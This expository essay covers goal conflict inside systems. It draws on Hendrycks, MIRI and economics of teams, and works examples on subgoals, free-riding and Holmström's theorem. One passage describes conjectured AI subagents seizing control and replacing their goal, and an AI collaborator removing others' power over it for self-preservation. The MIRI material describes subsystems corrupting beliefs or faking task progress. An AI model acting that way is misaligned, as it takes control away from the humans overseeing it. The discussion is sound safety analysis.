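# Goal conflict inside coalitions of agents with different interests

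## What intrasystem goal conflict is, and its two causes

Intrasystem goal conflict is a clash between the goals or interests of a system's parts that distorts what the whole system does. The system may be a company, a government, an organism or a group of AI programs working on one task. The term comes from the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Hendrycks used it to describe one way an AI system could fail its operators even though they had specified its goal correctly, but the pattern is much older than AI.

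The managers of a washing machine company want long-run profit, and they give the purchasing department a target of cutting the average price of parts by a tenth. The buyers hit the target by switching to a cheaper door seal, but the seals leak, and the repairs cost the company more than the buyers saved. The buyers wanted only what the managers had asked for. The fault lay in the target, which included the price of parts but not the cost of repairs.

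Anna and Ben set up a delivery firm, and both want it to make money. Ben also owns a garage, and he sends the firm's vans there for servicing at well above the going rate, so the firm earns less and Ben earns more. The conflict arises because Ben already owned the garage and wanted it to do well before the firm existed, not because someone gave him a badly written target.

Both businesses lose money because a part works against the whole, but the causes differ. The washing-machine company's loss comes from modularization, because it divided one complex goal into simpler subgoals and gave each to a separate part. The delivery firm's loss comes from being a coalition, a group of agents that act together for a shared goal but that existed, or have interests, apart from the group.

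### Terms

Here, a system is a set of parts whose combined behaviour an observer can sensibly describe as pursuing some result. A part is anything inside the system that affects that behaviour and has a goal or interest that can be stated separately, such as a department, a person, a gene or a program. A goal is the result a part or system steers toward, whether or not somebody assigned it. An interest is anything that would leave a part better off by its own measure, whether or not the part is currently pursuing it.

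Neither word requires a mind. Biologists routinely treat an evolved organism as if it were an agent pursuing survival or reproduction, and treat its traits as strategies to that end. The University of Bristol's summary of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, by the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha, calls this habit "agential thinking" and describes it as a deliberate transfer of concepts from rational human agents to the living world. Okasha begins by asking whether the transfer is justified.

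A coalition's shared goal is the result that all its members want and that brings them together, which for Anna and Ben is a profitable firm. A private interest is something a member wants for itself apart from that goal, such as business for Ben's garage. A member's outside option is what it would get if it left the coalition or joined another. Suppose that Anna and Ben earn 100,000 a year together, while Anna could earn 30,000 by driving alone and Ben 40,000. The amounts they could earn alone are their outside options. A member free-rides when it contributes less than its part but still shares in the result, as Ben would if he worked half days and drew a full share.

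The core is the set of divisions of a coalition's gains that no subgroup could improve on by leaving. If *v*(*S*) is the amount that a subgroup *S* could secure by itself, and *N* is the whole coalition, then a division that gives each member *i* the amount *x*ᵢ lies in the core when the amounts add up to *v*(*N*) and the members of every subgroup *S* together get at least *v*(*S*). For the delivery firm, this means that Anna gets at least 30,000, Ben gets at least 40,000, and the two shares add up to 100,000. Anna's share can therefore lie anywhere between 30,000 and 60,000. A division in the core gives neither of them a reason to leave, but Ben still has a reason to overcharge for servicing, and they can still haggle over the 30,000 that remains after both minimums are met.

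A principal is the person or agent that another agent acts for. *Aligned with Whom* (2022) uses the word for whoever operates an AI system, and distinguishes three tasks that can go wrong for the operator: working out what the goal is, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to translate it correctly into actions. A subagent is an agent that acts as part of a larger agent or system. The buyers in the washing-machine company are subagents with a clear principal, their managers, while Ben acts partly for Anna and partly for himself.

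Some writing on AI also uses "coalition" to describe a single mind. *The coalitional frame*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, treats one agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests and bargain with one another. The coalitions discussed here have members that one could find, or whose interests one could describe, apart from the group.

### Hendrycks's definition and unity of purpose

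Hendrycks defines intrasystem goal conflict as "the clash of different subsystems' interests" when that clash distorts how the overall system functions. The distortion matters as much as the clash, because many systems work well even though their parts have different interests. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, argues that conflicting goals may even make an autonomous system more stable and reliable. He points out that people hold many goals at once and have elaborate ways of regulating the conflict between them, which designers of artificial agents might copy. This analogy from human psychology does not establish that such a machine would be safer, but it is a good reason not to count every disagreement between parts as a failure.

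Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2024), a set of lecture slides, gives an earlier and looser definition, in which goal conflict arises whenever parts of a system have different goals. It doesn't mention distortion. The slides list goal conflict among the limits of using objectives to control AI. In a bureaucracy, for example, the organization may pursue a different objective in practice from the one set at the top. Delegation is often necessary to stay competitive, but delegates may distort or subvert the efforts of whoever delegates to them.

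The same slides distinguish goal conflict from another limit of objectives, the gap between what individuals want and what their actions add up to. In one model of neighbourhoods, residents move house unless more than a third of their neighbours belong to their own group. They end up far more segregated than this mild preference requires. Hendrycks also puts collective action problems in this category, where one player takes on the burden of contributing and others receive the benefit. The two categories overlap when the players have formed a coalition, because a member who leaves the burden to others is putting private interest ahead of a shared goal inside one system. Such free-riding therefore belongs under intrasystem goal conflict, even though the slides classify it differently.

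Hendrycks's textbook builds up to its definition from evolution, starting with cases in which the interests of propagating information, such as a gene, diverge from those of the larger thing that contains it. His examples include mitochondrial genes that favour daughters at a cost to sons, and gut bacteria that multiply at their host's expense. He then describes three conflicts at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: the 2017 power struggle that ended with Elon Musk's exit, the 2020 disagreements after which some employees left to found Anthropic, and the board's 2023 attempt to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. He holds that all these examples involve information and its container. That description suits genes better than it suits OpenAI, where the quarrels, as he recounts them, were about who should influence the development of AI and did not involve copying information. The definition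 does not depend on this framing.

Intrasystem goal conflict damages unity of purpose, which a system has when its goals are aligned at every level of its internal organization. Hendrycks takes the idea from Okasha. According to a review of Okasha's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha regards unity of purpose as a precondition for describing something as an agent at all. Organisms readily meet this condition, while genes and groups generally do not, which is why organisms are the standard examples of biological agents. Hendrycks instead uses the idea to explain performance, claiming that a system that loses unity of purpose becomes less able to carry out its system-level goals. The two uses are compatible, and together they imply that if a system's parts conflict badly enough, it may be a mistake to attribute goals to the system as a whole. AI Safety Book's *Intrasystem Conflict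 Causes*, an online appendix to the textbook, similarly concludes that such conflict may keep an AI system from behaving as a unified agent.

Unity of purpose has to hold at "every level", down to the individual employee. Even if the washing-machine company's managers and purchasing department agreed completely on what to buy, the company would lack unity of purpose if one buyer took gifts from a supplier.

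Hendrycks's own analogy is the political coup, in which agents within a political system seize power, disrupt how it works, and usually change its goals once the old leaders are gone. He expects that something similar could happen when an AI agent assigns parts of its goal to subagents, which may take over and replace the original goal with their own. It could also happen in joint projects between humans and AI agents. An AI collaborator with a goal of self-preservation might try to remove any power others have over it, much as a human collaborator may betray a principal. The combined system would then act differently from one united in pursuing the humans' goal. The textbook presents these as conjectures about possible systems.

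Hendrycks's textbook describes both causes of conflict but does not distinguish them. In a chapter on complex systems, he warns that breaking a goal into subgoals can distort it, because such a system is more than the sum of its parts. His example is a politician who wants to improve life in a district, adopts employment as a subgoal, and ends up approving a factory that brings jobs but is likely to leak toxic waste. The politician has no stake in the factory, but has let the subgoal of employment replace the goal of improving life in the district. Alongside this example, Hendrycks lists company departments that capture power and subordinates who overthrow the leader who appointed them. These cases have a different cause, since a subordinate who plans a coup wants the leader's job and has not mistaken a subgoal for the goal.

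### Two causal chains

Modularization begins with a goal too complex for any single part to pursue directly. The goal is usually divided into a hierarchy, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes as abstract goals at the top, increasingly specific subgoals below them, and executable actions at the bottom. Every subgoal omits something that matters to the whole system, because a part that had to weigh everything would gain nothing from the division of labour. The harder a part pursues its subgoal, the more freely it sacrifices whatever the subgoal omits. Sometimes another part was relying on what is sacrificed, and the two work against each other, as happened when one US agency urged Americans to eat more cheese while another urged them to eat less saturated fat. In other cases no second part objects, and the system as a whole bears the loss.

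One example of a badly designed target comes from Northern Ireland. Hendrycks recounts that in 2012 a government department there wanted a larger share of energy to come from renewable sources and offered businesses subsidies for renewable heating. The subsidy was slightly higher than the cost of the wood pellets it paid for, so businesses could profit by burning more than they needed, and there were reports of people heating empty buildings. The businesses were following their own interests, but they were outside the department. Inside it, by this account, politicians were trying to reach a percentage, and wasted heat counted toward it just as useful heat did.

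*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) considers AI agents that split a task and delegate the parts to other agents, which may split them again. The person's original instruction partly constrains the final outcome, but it constrains the intermediate subgoals less as the chain of delegation gets longer. Another agent could monitor how subgoals are created, but someone would have to monitor that agent too.

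The AI paper *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the general difficulty subsystem alignment, which means keeping an agent's subsystems from working at cross purposes and keeping processes inside it from optimizing for goals that nobody intended. In its online text on the subject, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes the practical problem as how to get a subsystem to do a task, rather than convince the wider system that it is doing the task, without giving it the entire set of goals. MIRI suggests that this might not be very hard where humans design the subsystem completely or an AI sets the subgoal explicitly. That holds only if the designer already knows how to delegate goals robustly, which is a lot to assume.

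A coalition forms when agents with their own interests each expect to get more by acting together than by staying out. Joining gives them a shared goal but does not change their private interests. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), an entity is free to set the goals of its own subsystems, though choosing them well is hard. When a separate entity runs a subsystem, the larger entity cannot simply change that entity's goals. For example, Anna can change the firm's delivery schedule but not what Ben wants for his garage.

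The next step is opportunity. Each member controls part of the joint work, and sooner or later it can do something that serves its private interest but harms the shared goal. It may contribute less, divert business to itself, or threaten to leave unless its share grows. Whether it does so depends on how much it would gain and on what the others can see and prevent. Ben may never send an inflated invoice if Anna reads the garage's invoices and compares prices, and his interest in the garage would do no harm if the firm used bicycles. When a member does act, the firm behaves differently from how a single owner with the same shared goal would have chosen, and this difference is the distortion in Hendrycks's definition.

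Both causes can affect the same part of a system. If the head of purchasing at the washing-machine company also wants a larger staff, she has both a badly chosen target from her managers and a private interest. She might defend the cheap seals because the target rewards them, or because new rounds of supplier negotiations would justify hiring more buyers. The machines would leak in either case, so the leaks alone would not tell the managers which reason she had.

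## How dividing one goal into parts produces conflict

Dividing a goal among the parts of a system can put them in conflict even when none has interests of its own, as with the buyers who chose the cheap door seal. Parts may also acquire their own interests over time, but this kind of conflict doesn't depend on them.

### Why subgoals stand in for the goal

According to *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023), a paper on how managers choose targets, the path to an organization's ultimate goal may be too long and complex for an individual employee to plan. A subgoal helps if focusing on it brings employees closer to the ultimate goal than pursuing that goal directly would. A subgoal can meet this condition and still leave out much of what the ultimate goal includes.

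*Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009) describes a firm in which everyone wants to maximize discounted cash flow, the total of future cash with later money counted for less. A salesperson cannot work out how phoning a stranger will affect that total, and a scientist cannot work out how synthesizing a variant of a molecule will. The firm therefore sets targets that it can count, such as calls made, molecules synthesized or patents filed, and expects them to add up to cash flow, but sometimes they don't.

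*Reframing AI Loss of Control* gives two conditions for a working system: its subsystems must pursue their subgoals, and those subgoals must contribute to the larger system's goals. The buyers met the first condition when they cut the price of parts, but the seals they bought did not contribute to the larger system's goals.

*Introducing Multiobjective Complex Systems* (2018), a mathematical paper, treats a large problem as a set of smaller ones. If the smaller problems are independent, different people can solve them separately, and any combination of their best solutions is among the best for the whole problem. But when constraints link the smaller problems, their separate best solutions generally cannot all be carried out together, and the people in charge need a way to resolve the conflict.

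The link between parts is often a resource that several of them need, such as money, staff or time. It can also be a side effect of one part's work on another. Ethiraj and Levinthal give the example of a car salesman who pushes factory-installed options and so takes sales from a colleague who sells equivalent equipment to be fitted after purchase. Similarly, one team in a firm may develop a new product while another refines the existing one. Even if the teams never meet, the new design may make the refinements obsolete.

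### A worked example

Suppose the washing-machine company has ten engineers to divide between the motor and the electronics of a new machine. If *x* engineers work on the motor and *y* on the electronics, the machine is worth *V* = *x* × *y*. A machine that lacks either part is worth nothing, however good the other part is. Since *x* + *y* = 10, the value equals *x*(10 − *x*), which reaches its maximum of 25 when five engineers work on each part.

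The managers now tell the motor department to maximize *x* and the electronics department to maximize *y*. The department that asks for engineers first has no reason to stop at five. If the motor department claims eight, two remain for electronics and *V* falls to 16. If it claims all ten, *V* falls to 0, even though the motor department has maximized *x* as instructed.

With eight engineers on the motor and two on the electronics, moving one from the motor to the electronics would raise *V* from 16 to 21, but the motor department would record the move as a loss of one. With *y* fixed, each additional motor engineer adds *y* to the value of the machine. The value of the motor department's work therefore depends on *y*, which its target leaves out.

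Hendrycks's warning that a goal may not be the sum of its parts is literally true here, because *V* is a product. If the machine were worth *x* + *y*, every division of the ten engineers would give a value of 10. The departments might still quarrel over engineers, but the outcome would not affect the machine's value.

If the managers give both departments *V* as their target, the conflict disappears. A motor department with eight engineers would give three to the other department without being asked. But it would have to know the formula for *V* and how many engineers the other department has, and the managers divided the goal partly so that it wouldn't need to know these things.

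### One goal, different information

Even departments that both want the highest *V* can choose badly if each knows only some of the facts. Economists study this problem in team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. He places the theory between the study of one person deciding under uncertainty and game theory, which also covers players whose interests differ.

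Suppose the company will have either ten engineers or six, with equal probability, because some may have to finish another project. Only the motor department knows which. The electronics department must first choose how many engineers to take, and the motor department takes everyone who is left.

If the electronics department asks for five engineers, the best request when the pool has ten, *V* will be 25 with a pool of ten but only 5 with a pool of six, an average of 15. If it asks for four, *V* will be 24 or 8, an average of 16, and no other fixed number does better. If both departments knew the size of the pool, they could divide it equally each time and get 25 or 9, an average of 17. The team loses an average of 1 because one department doesn't know the size of the pool, even though everyone on the team wants only the highest *V*.

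Team theory is used to find the best rules that members can agree on in advance, given what each of them will know. In this case the best rule is for the electronics department to ask for four. The theory can also be used to calculate what information is worth. Telling the electronics department the size of the pool is worthwhile if it costs less than 1.

Groves and Radner (1972) apply this method to a team of enterprise managers who use scarce resources allotted by a resource manager. They calculate the best decision rules under several kinds of communication, including messages about prices and demand. Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, ask how much communication such a team needs. They compare a team in which every member decides with full information to one in which only the resource manager does and the others act on local information.

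The economist Theodore Groves points out that the standard team problem involves no incentive problem, because the members' interests don't conflict. Such a team needs better information or better rules for using what its members know. Neither would have helped when the motor department claimed eight engineers. Even if the department had known the formula, the size of the pool and its colleagues' needs, its target would have given it no reason to use that knowledge.

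### Subsystem alignment

The same difficulty arises inside a single artificial agent. MIRI's text on subsystem alignment gives the example of an agent that builds houses. Splitting the task may be the only efficient way to finish it, but the agent should not create a subagent that cares only about stairs, because that subagent would have no reason to stop when the staircase took up space needed for bedrooms. The subagent should care about stairs only in the context of houses, so that its subgoal "points back" to the main goal.

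The designers cannot achieve this by giving the subagent the whole goal of building a good house, because the agent would then contain a second house-builder, with all the complexity that the division was meant to remove. The subagent needs something smaller that still keeps it from damaging the house, and MIRI offers no general method for finding it.

MIRI also considers an agent with one subsystem that forms accurate beliefs and another that acts, using those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the acting subsystem becomes much more capable than the other, it may find it easier to corrupt the beliefs than to improve its results. MIRI concedes that this design is not very realistic, but concludes from it that a system should not depend on its parts being similarly powerful. In the engineers example, two departments that argue equally well for more staff might settle on five each, and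 the company would get the full 25 even though its targets were badly chosen. The fault would show only when one department got a better negotiator.

MIRI's text also appeared on the forum LessWrong as Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), and readers there questioned how far the problem extends. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the argument seems to assume subagents with long-term goals. An agent could instead pursue a subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or with only normal strategies. When Shah writes a post, for example, he aims to write a good one and rarely thinks about how it serves his larger goals, but he does not recheck every word or shorten every sentence as much as possible.

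A rough limit can remove most of the damage. If the managers let neither department have more than six engineers, the worst possible split is six and four, which gives 24 out of a possible 25. Both departments still have one-sided targets, and neither has to understand the other's work. To set this limit, however, the managers must know that the best split is near the middle.

Another commenter, who builds machine learning models and writes as nostalgebraist, described one of his models that can only choose which items from a list to show a user. He argued that even a vastly more capable system could do little harm through that one output. David Manheim replied that the problem arises however clever a subsystem is, because its goal will leave something out if its designers cannot give it the full one. His example is a medical AI that tries to learn how well treatments work. If it pursued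 knowledge alone, it would keep repeating an uncertain treatment to get a precise estimate, even when this was worse for patients.

Manheim is right that a limit doesn't add what the subgoal leaves out, and Shah and nostalgebraist are right that it can reduce the harm the omission does. Limits work less well when nobody can say beforehand which actions are safe, as with the uncertain treatment. MIRI adds that designers eventually run out of ways to split a problem explicitly and have to search for solutions by trial and error. That search may produce a subsystem with a goal that nobody chose.

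### Simulated organizations with many goals

Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulations suggest that giving every part the whole goal whenever possible is not the best policy for managers who cannot weigh one goal against another.

Their simulated firm makes 24 decisions, each with two possible settings, and divides them equally among four departments. It has between one and eight goals, such as lower costs or happier customers. Every decision affects every goal. The researchers drew each effect at random between 0 and 1, so a setting that helps one goal may help or hurt another. The firm's score on a goal is the average effect of its 24 decisions, and its overall performance is the average of its scores on all the goals.

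In each period one department changes one decision and keeps the change only if no goal gets worse. Ethiraj and Levinthal ran each experiment for 250 periods and repeated it 250 times. In the simplest version, where the effect of one decision doesn't depend on the others, performance starts at about 0.5 and rises to about 0.66 with one goal but only to 0.58 with two. With eight goals, performance doesn't improve.

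A short calculation explains these figures. The alternative setting of a decision is better for any one goal half the time, so it is better for all *G* goals with probability (1/2)^*G*. When it is better, it raises each score for that decision by a third on average. Expected performance after the firm has tried every decision is therefore

1/2 + (1/3) × (1/2)^*G*.

This gives 0.67 for one goal, 0.58 for two and 0.501 for eight. With eight goals, only one change in 256 passes the test, and the firm has 24 to try. The firm stops changing even though its managers all want the same things and have the same information. Ethiraj and Levinthal therefore distinguish this problem from team theory and the economics of conflicting interests.

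They then linked the decisions, so that the effect of one depended on how others were set. Of the 120 links, 90 ran within departments and 30 between them. Firms with one, two or four goals did slightly better than before, because the links sometimes moved them out of a mediocre arrangement, but firms with eight goals froze again.

Ethiraj and Levinthal used simulations to test three ways for a firm to handle several goals. The whole firm could pursue one goal and ignore the rest, it could pursue one goal at a time and switch periodically, or each department could receive its own goal or pair of goals. They cite Komatsu, the Japanese maker of earth-moving equipment, as a real example of switching. It concentrated on quality in the early 1960s, on costs from 1965 to 1970, and then on expansion abroad. All three methods worked better than asking everyone to satisfy every goal. They did about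 equally well with four goals, but with eight, dividing the goals among departments worked best because someone was then attending to each goal.

The departments did undermine one another, but the firm gained more from their progress than it lost from the damage. When Ethiraj and Levinthal connected the departments' work more closely, dividing the goals helped less because each department's improvements kept disrupting the others. *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, an article from the McCombs School of Business, similarly recommends separate units when a firm creates economic and social value through different activities that need different skills, and a single unit when one activity creates both.

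The result does not contradict the example of the engineers, because *V* already combines *x* and *y* into one number. The simulated managers have a list of goals and no rule for weighing one against another. Ethiraj and Levinthal acknowledge that if managers could reduce the list to a single number, the problem would be trivial and most of their results would not hold. They support their assumption with research on how people handle money, which finds that people keep separate mental budgets for food, clothing and entertainment and struggle to combine them.

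That research makes it plausible that managers weigh goals poorly, but the simulated managers do not weigh them at all. They reject a change that greatly improves seven goals if it slightly harms the eighth. Ethiraj and Levinthal found similar patterns when they varied the number of decisions, departments, links and goals, but in the checks they report, managers still reject any change that harms one of their goals. A real manager who accepted a few more complaints in exchange for much higher sales would avoid part of the freeze. The simulations are therefore better evidence that partial goals can help than of how much they help.

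### The cheese campaigns

Hendrycks writes that the US Department of Agriculture promoted cheese in 2010 to help the dairy industry, while the Food and Drug Administration campaigned against saturated fat. According to press reports from the time, the Department of Agriculture ran both campaigns, which makes the case a better example of one organization with a divided goal.

The department's warnings about fat helped create a dairy surplus that its marketing then tried to sell. Maclean's reported in *U.S. pushes cheese sales while warning about saturated fat* that Americans were buying more low-fat milk because of the warnings, which left a surplus of whole milk and milk fat. Dairy Management, a non-profit serving as a marketing arm of the department, looked for ways to sell the surplus as cheese. It helped Domino's develop pizzas with 40 per cent more cheese and spent $12 million advertising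 them. Meanwhile, according to The Week's *America's cheese addiction*, the department was advising people who ordered pizza to ask for "half the cheese".

Each side could succeed by its own measure while making the other's work harder. Dairy Management judged its programme by how much cheese people ate, as Consumerist noted in *Government Spends Millions Helping Domino's & Taco Bell Serve More Cheese* (2010), and that measure did not account for their health. Rosa DeLauro, who chaired the congressional subcommittee responsible for the department's budget, blamed its "conflicting missions" in her office's statement *DeLauro Questions USDA's Role in Promoting Food Products* (2010).

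A government may reasonably want both prosperous farmers and healthy citizens. Boettger and Greer (1994) argue in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that modern organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that reward systems that look foolish may reflect this. On their view, the two campaigns alone do not prove that the department was badly designed. We would also need to know whether anyone had compared the gain to farmers with the harm to health, or whether the outcome just depended on which campaign was more persuasive.

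The case is not purely one of modularization, because dairy farmers would have wanted to sell more cheese whether or not the department had made it a target. Consumerist reported that most of the money for promoting cheese came from a fee on the dairy industry. The Conversation's *US government pushes pizza to help the cheese industry* puts the return to farmers at $4.43 in extra revenue for every dollar the programme spent on raising demand for cheese.

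## Why agents with different interests join, and the conflict they bring with them

An agent can expect to gain from joining a coalition and still hope that the others will do most of the work.

### The condition for joining

In the simplest model, a member's payoff is its share of what the coalition produces minus the cost of its own contribution. If *x* is the joint output, *s*ᵢ(*x*) is the part that member *i* receives, and *c*(*e*ᵢ) is what effort *e*ᵢ costs that member, then

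payoff of *i* = *s*ᵢ(*x*) − *c*(*e*ᵢ).

Effort here means anything a member gives up for the coalition, including a chance to profit at its expense. If Ben has his own garage but sends the delivery firm's vans to a cheaper one, his effort includes the business his garage loses.

A member joins, and stays, if its payoff is at least as high as its outside option, which for Anna is 30,000.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), the economist Bengt Holmström explains why a contract must do more than get an agent to join. He considers a principal who hires an agent but cannot see how hard the agent works. The contract must leave the agent at least as well off as they would be elsewhere, or they will refuse it. It must also make the agent best off when they put in the effort that the principal wants.

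These conditions differ because an agent decides whether to join by comparing the contract with having no contract, but decides how hard to work after signing, by comparing levels of effort. A guaranteed 50,000 a year would bring Anna into the firm but would give her no financial reason to deliver one more parcel.

### Two programmers

Clara and Dan are programmers who work from home. Working alone, each earns *e* from effort *e*, at a private cost of *e*²/2. Earnings minus cost are greatest at an effort of 1, so each has an outside option worth 0.5.

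If they write a program together, each can correct the other's mistakes, and every unit of effort earns 2 instead of 1. Their income is 2(*e*₁ + *e*₂), which they split equally, so Clara's payoff is

*e*₁ + *e*₂ − *e*₁²/2.

One more unit of Clara's effort adds 2 to their income, but half of that goes to Dan, so she stops when more effort would cost her over 1 per unit. Since the cost per extra unit equals *e*₁, she chooses an effort of 1, whatever Dan does. Dan reasons the same way. Together they earn 4. Each receives 2 and, after an effort cost of 0.5, nets 1.5, which is three times what each netted alone.

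They would do better still if both chose an effort of 2. They would earn 8, and each would receive 4, spend 2 and net 2. But if Dan works at 2, Clara nets 2 by matching him and 2.5 by working at 1. Dan would then net only 1, which is still twice what he could get by leaving. He would have no reason to leave unless Clara's effort fell below 0.5. Being able to leave protects Dan from netting less than 0.5, but it does not make Clara match his effort.

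In the washing-machine company, the conflict disappeared once both departments had the whole goal and the information to pursue it. The two programmers, Clara and Dan, already have both, and neither has a badly written target. They still contribute too little because each bears the full burden of an extra hour of work but receives only half of what it earns.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* calls this a collective action problem and distinguishes it from a coordination problem, where people only lack information, as the electronics department did. However much Clara and Dan talked, each would still gain by working less than they had agreed.

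### More members, less effort

Now suppose that *n* programmers share the income equally and that each unit of effort still earns 2. Each member receives 2/*n* from an extra unit of effort, and so chooses an effort of 2/*n*. The group would still do best if everyone chose an effort of 2, which would give each member a net payoff of 2.

| Members | Effort of each | Joint income | Net payoff of each |
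|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 4 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.47 |

The joint income never rises above 4, because each new member's effort only makes up for what the others stop doing. With eight members, each member's payoff falls below the 0.5 they could earn alone, so they leave, even though each could have netted 2 if all had stayed and worked. A group can therefore fail the condition for joining just because its members free-ride.

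Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, tested almost the same model on 408 paid volunteers in nine experiments. In the version with equal sharing, six people each chose an effort between 0 and 100, at a cost of *e*²/100. Each unit of effort earned the group 1.5, and chance moved the group's output up or down by as much as 40 units. The best effort for the group was 75 each, but a self-interested member would choose 12.5. On average, each member would net about 56 if everyone chose 75 and about 17 if everyone chose 12.5.

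The volunteers' effort approached the lower figure near the end of the experiment. But groups that had got used to high effort under an earlier payment scheme tended to keep it up under the next one. The model therefore predicts where effort drifts under equal sharing better than it predicts a particular group's effort at a given time.

### Holmström's result on teams

Dividing the income unequally does not help. If Clara receives 70 per cent of it, she works at 1.4 and Dan at 0.6, and together they still earn 4. A more complex rule, with bonuses or sudden cuts in pay, might work. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) examined the problem for groups in general. Moral hazard is a person's temptation to take less care or work less hard when somebody else bears part of the loss and cannot see what that person did.

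Border (2004), in lecture notes also called *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the assumptions:

- The team has at least two members, and each chooses an effort that the others cannot observe. They see only the total output.
- Output rises with everyone's effort, smoothly and without accelerating.
- A member's payoff is money minus the cost of effort. That cost also rises smoothly, and each further unit costs at least as much as the one before.
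- Some combination of efforts, with everybody contributing, gives the largest possible surplus of output over costs, and that surplus is positive.

A sharing rule specifies what each member receives at every level of output. It balances the budget if the shares always add up to the whole output. Holmström proved that no budget-balancing rule makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium, meaning a set of efforts from which no member can gain by changing its own effort alone.

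To see why, suppose that everyone is working at the efficient level and one member slacks just enough to lower output by a small amount ε. At the efficient level, the effort saved is worth about as much to the slacker as the lost output, so the rule must cut the slacker's pay by at least about ε to deter slacking. But any of the *n* members could have caused the same drop, and nobody can tell who did, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by about ε, or *n*ε in total. A rule that always pays out all the output can cut total pay only by the ε that was lost, which equals *n*ε only when *n* is 1.

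For example, if Clara lowers her effort from 2 to 1.95, their income falls from 8 to 7.9 and she saves just under 0.1. To deter both programmers, the rule would have to cut each one's pay by nearly 0.1, or nearly 0.2 in total. But their income has fallen by only 0.1, and the rest must be shared between them. A heavier fine for Clara would be a bonus for Dan, who might then be tempted to slack himself.

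Border gives a shorter proof using calculus but warns that it covers only pay rules without jumps. The argument about ε also covers rules with jumps, so the theorem still holds when the rules include sudden cuts in pay, as long as the members keep all the money between them.

### Withholding the output

The programmers can solve this problem if they are willing to forfeit their income when it misses a target. Suppose they agree on a target of 8. If their income reaches 8, each receives 4, and if it falls short, neither receives anything.

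If Dan works at 2, Clara nets 2 by doing the same. With any less effort she would miss the target and receive nothing, so her best alternative is to do no work and net 0. More effort would cost her more without raising her pay. The same holds for Dan, so an effort of 2 from each is an equilibrium. They still share the whole 8, because the rule withholds money only when they miss the target.

The same rule has another equilibrium in which nobody works. If Clara expects Dan to do nothing, she does nothing either, because reaching the target alone would take an effort of 4, which would cost her 8 and bring her only 4. Both end up with 0, less than they would have earned apart. Whether the agreement is worth joining therefore depends on what each expects the other to do.

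The target also doesn't determine how they divide the work. If Dan does only 1.5, Clara's best response is to do the remaining 2.5. Dan then nets about 2.9 and Clara about 0.9. Members of a coalition can quarrel over such divisions even when they all want the joint result. Nalbantian and Schotter likewise point out that target contracts have many equilibria. In their experiments, groups that competed with each other for fixed prizes produced more on average than groups under any of the target schemes.

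If the programmers miss the target and earn 7.9, both would rather tear up the agreement and take 3.95 each than throw the income away. If they foresee this, the threat of losing the income will not deter them. As Rasmusen (1987) explains in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, they can make the threat credible by promising the money to an outsider, who would then refuse to renegotiate.

Holmström concludes that firms have owners because someone outside the team can run a payment scheme that does not balance the budget. This gives firms that partly separate ownership from labour an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among the workers. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had argued in 1972 that firms exist so that somebody can monitor the members of a team. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* contrasts this with Holmström's account, in which shareholders who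 never look at what the workers do are still useful because they can take whatever the workers do not receive.

But the outsider gets nothing if the team succeeds and everything if it falls just short. Rasmusen notes that this gives the outsider an interest in low output. In the example, the outsider could secretly offer Clara 5 to work at 1.95 instead of 2. She would net about 3.1 instead of 2, the outsider would keep 2.9 of the 7.9, and Dan would get nothing for his work. The programmers would therefore also need to watch the outsider they brought in to control their private interests.

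A different rule removes the equilibrium in which nobody works. In his lecture, Holmström describes a single agent who pays the principal a fixed rent and keeps everything above it, and so has every reason to work efficiently. Extended to the programmers, this rule gives each of them the entire income minus a fixed 4. Each then works at 2 whatever the other does, and at an income of 8 each still receives 4. But if they earned 9, the outsider would have to add 1, and if they earned less than 4, both programmers would owe the outsider money they may not have.

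The theorem also depends on members caring only about the average amount they expect to receive. Rasmusen shows that risk-averse members, who dislike gambles, can sometimes reach the efficient effort while keeping all the output. Under his "massacre" contract, low output triggers a lottery in which one member, chosen at random, takes the whole output and a penalty from each of the others. If the members dislike risk enough, or have enough to lose, nobody will risk the lottery by slacking, so it never takes place. The renegotiation problem remains, though, because everybody would prefer to cancel the lottery before the draw.

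These contracts work as described only if effort alone determines output. If a power cut could push the programmers' income below the target of 8, they would sometimes be punished even though both had worked hard.

### Olson and the size of groups

The best-known argument about free-riding in large groups is in Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that members have less reason to contribute as a group grows, and concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". Earlier writers on politics had often assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, this assumption is a fallacy of composition, because it treats what is good for a group as a reason for each member to contribute.

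David Hume described this difficulty in the eighteenth century. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together, since each knows the project will collapse if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people would find it hard even to plan the work, and each would look for an excuse to leave it to the others.

Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, give two reasons why growth might weaken a group. Each member's contribution seems to make less difference, and if the members divide the prize, each gets a smaller share. They agree that individuals tend to contribute less in larger groups. But a group's success depends on its members' total contribution, and many small contributions may add up to more than a few large ones.

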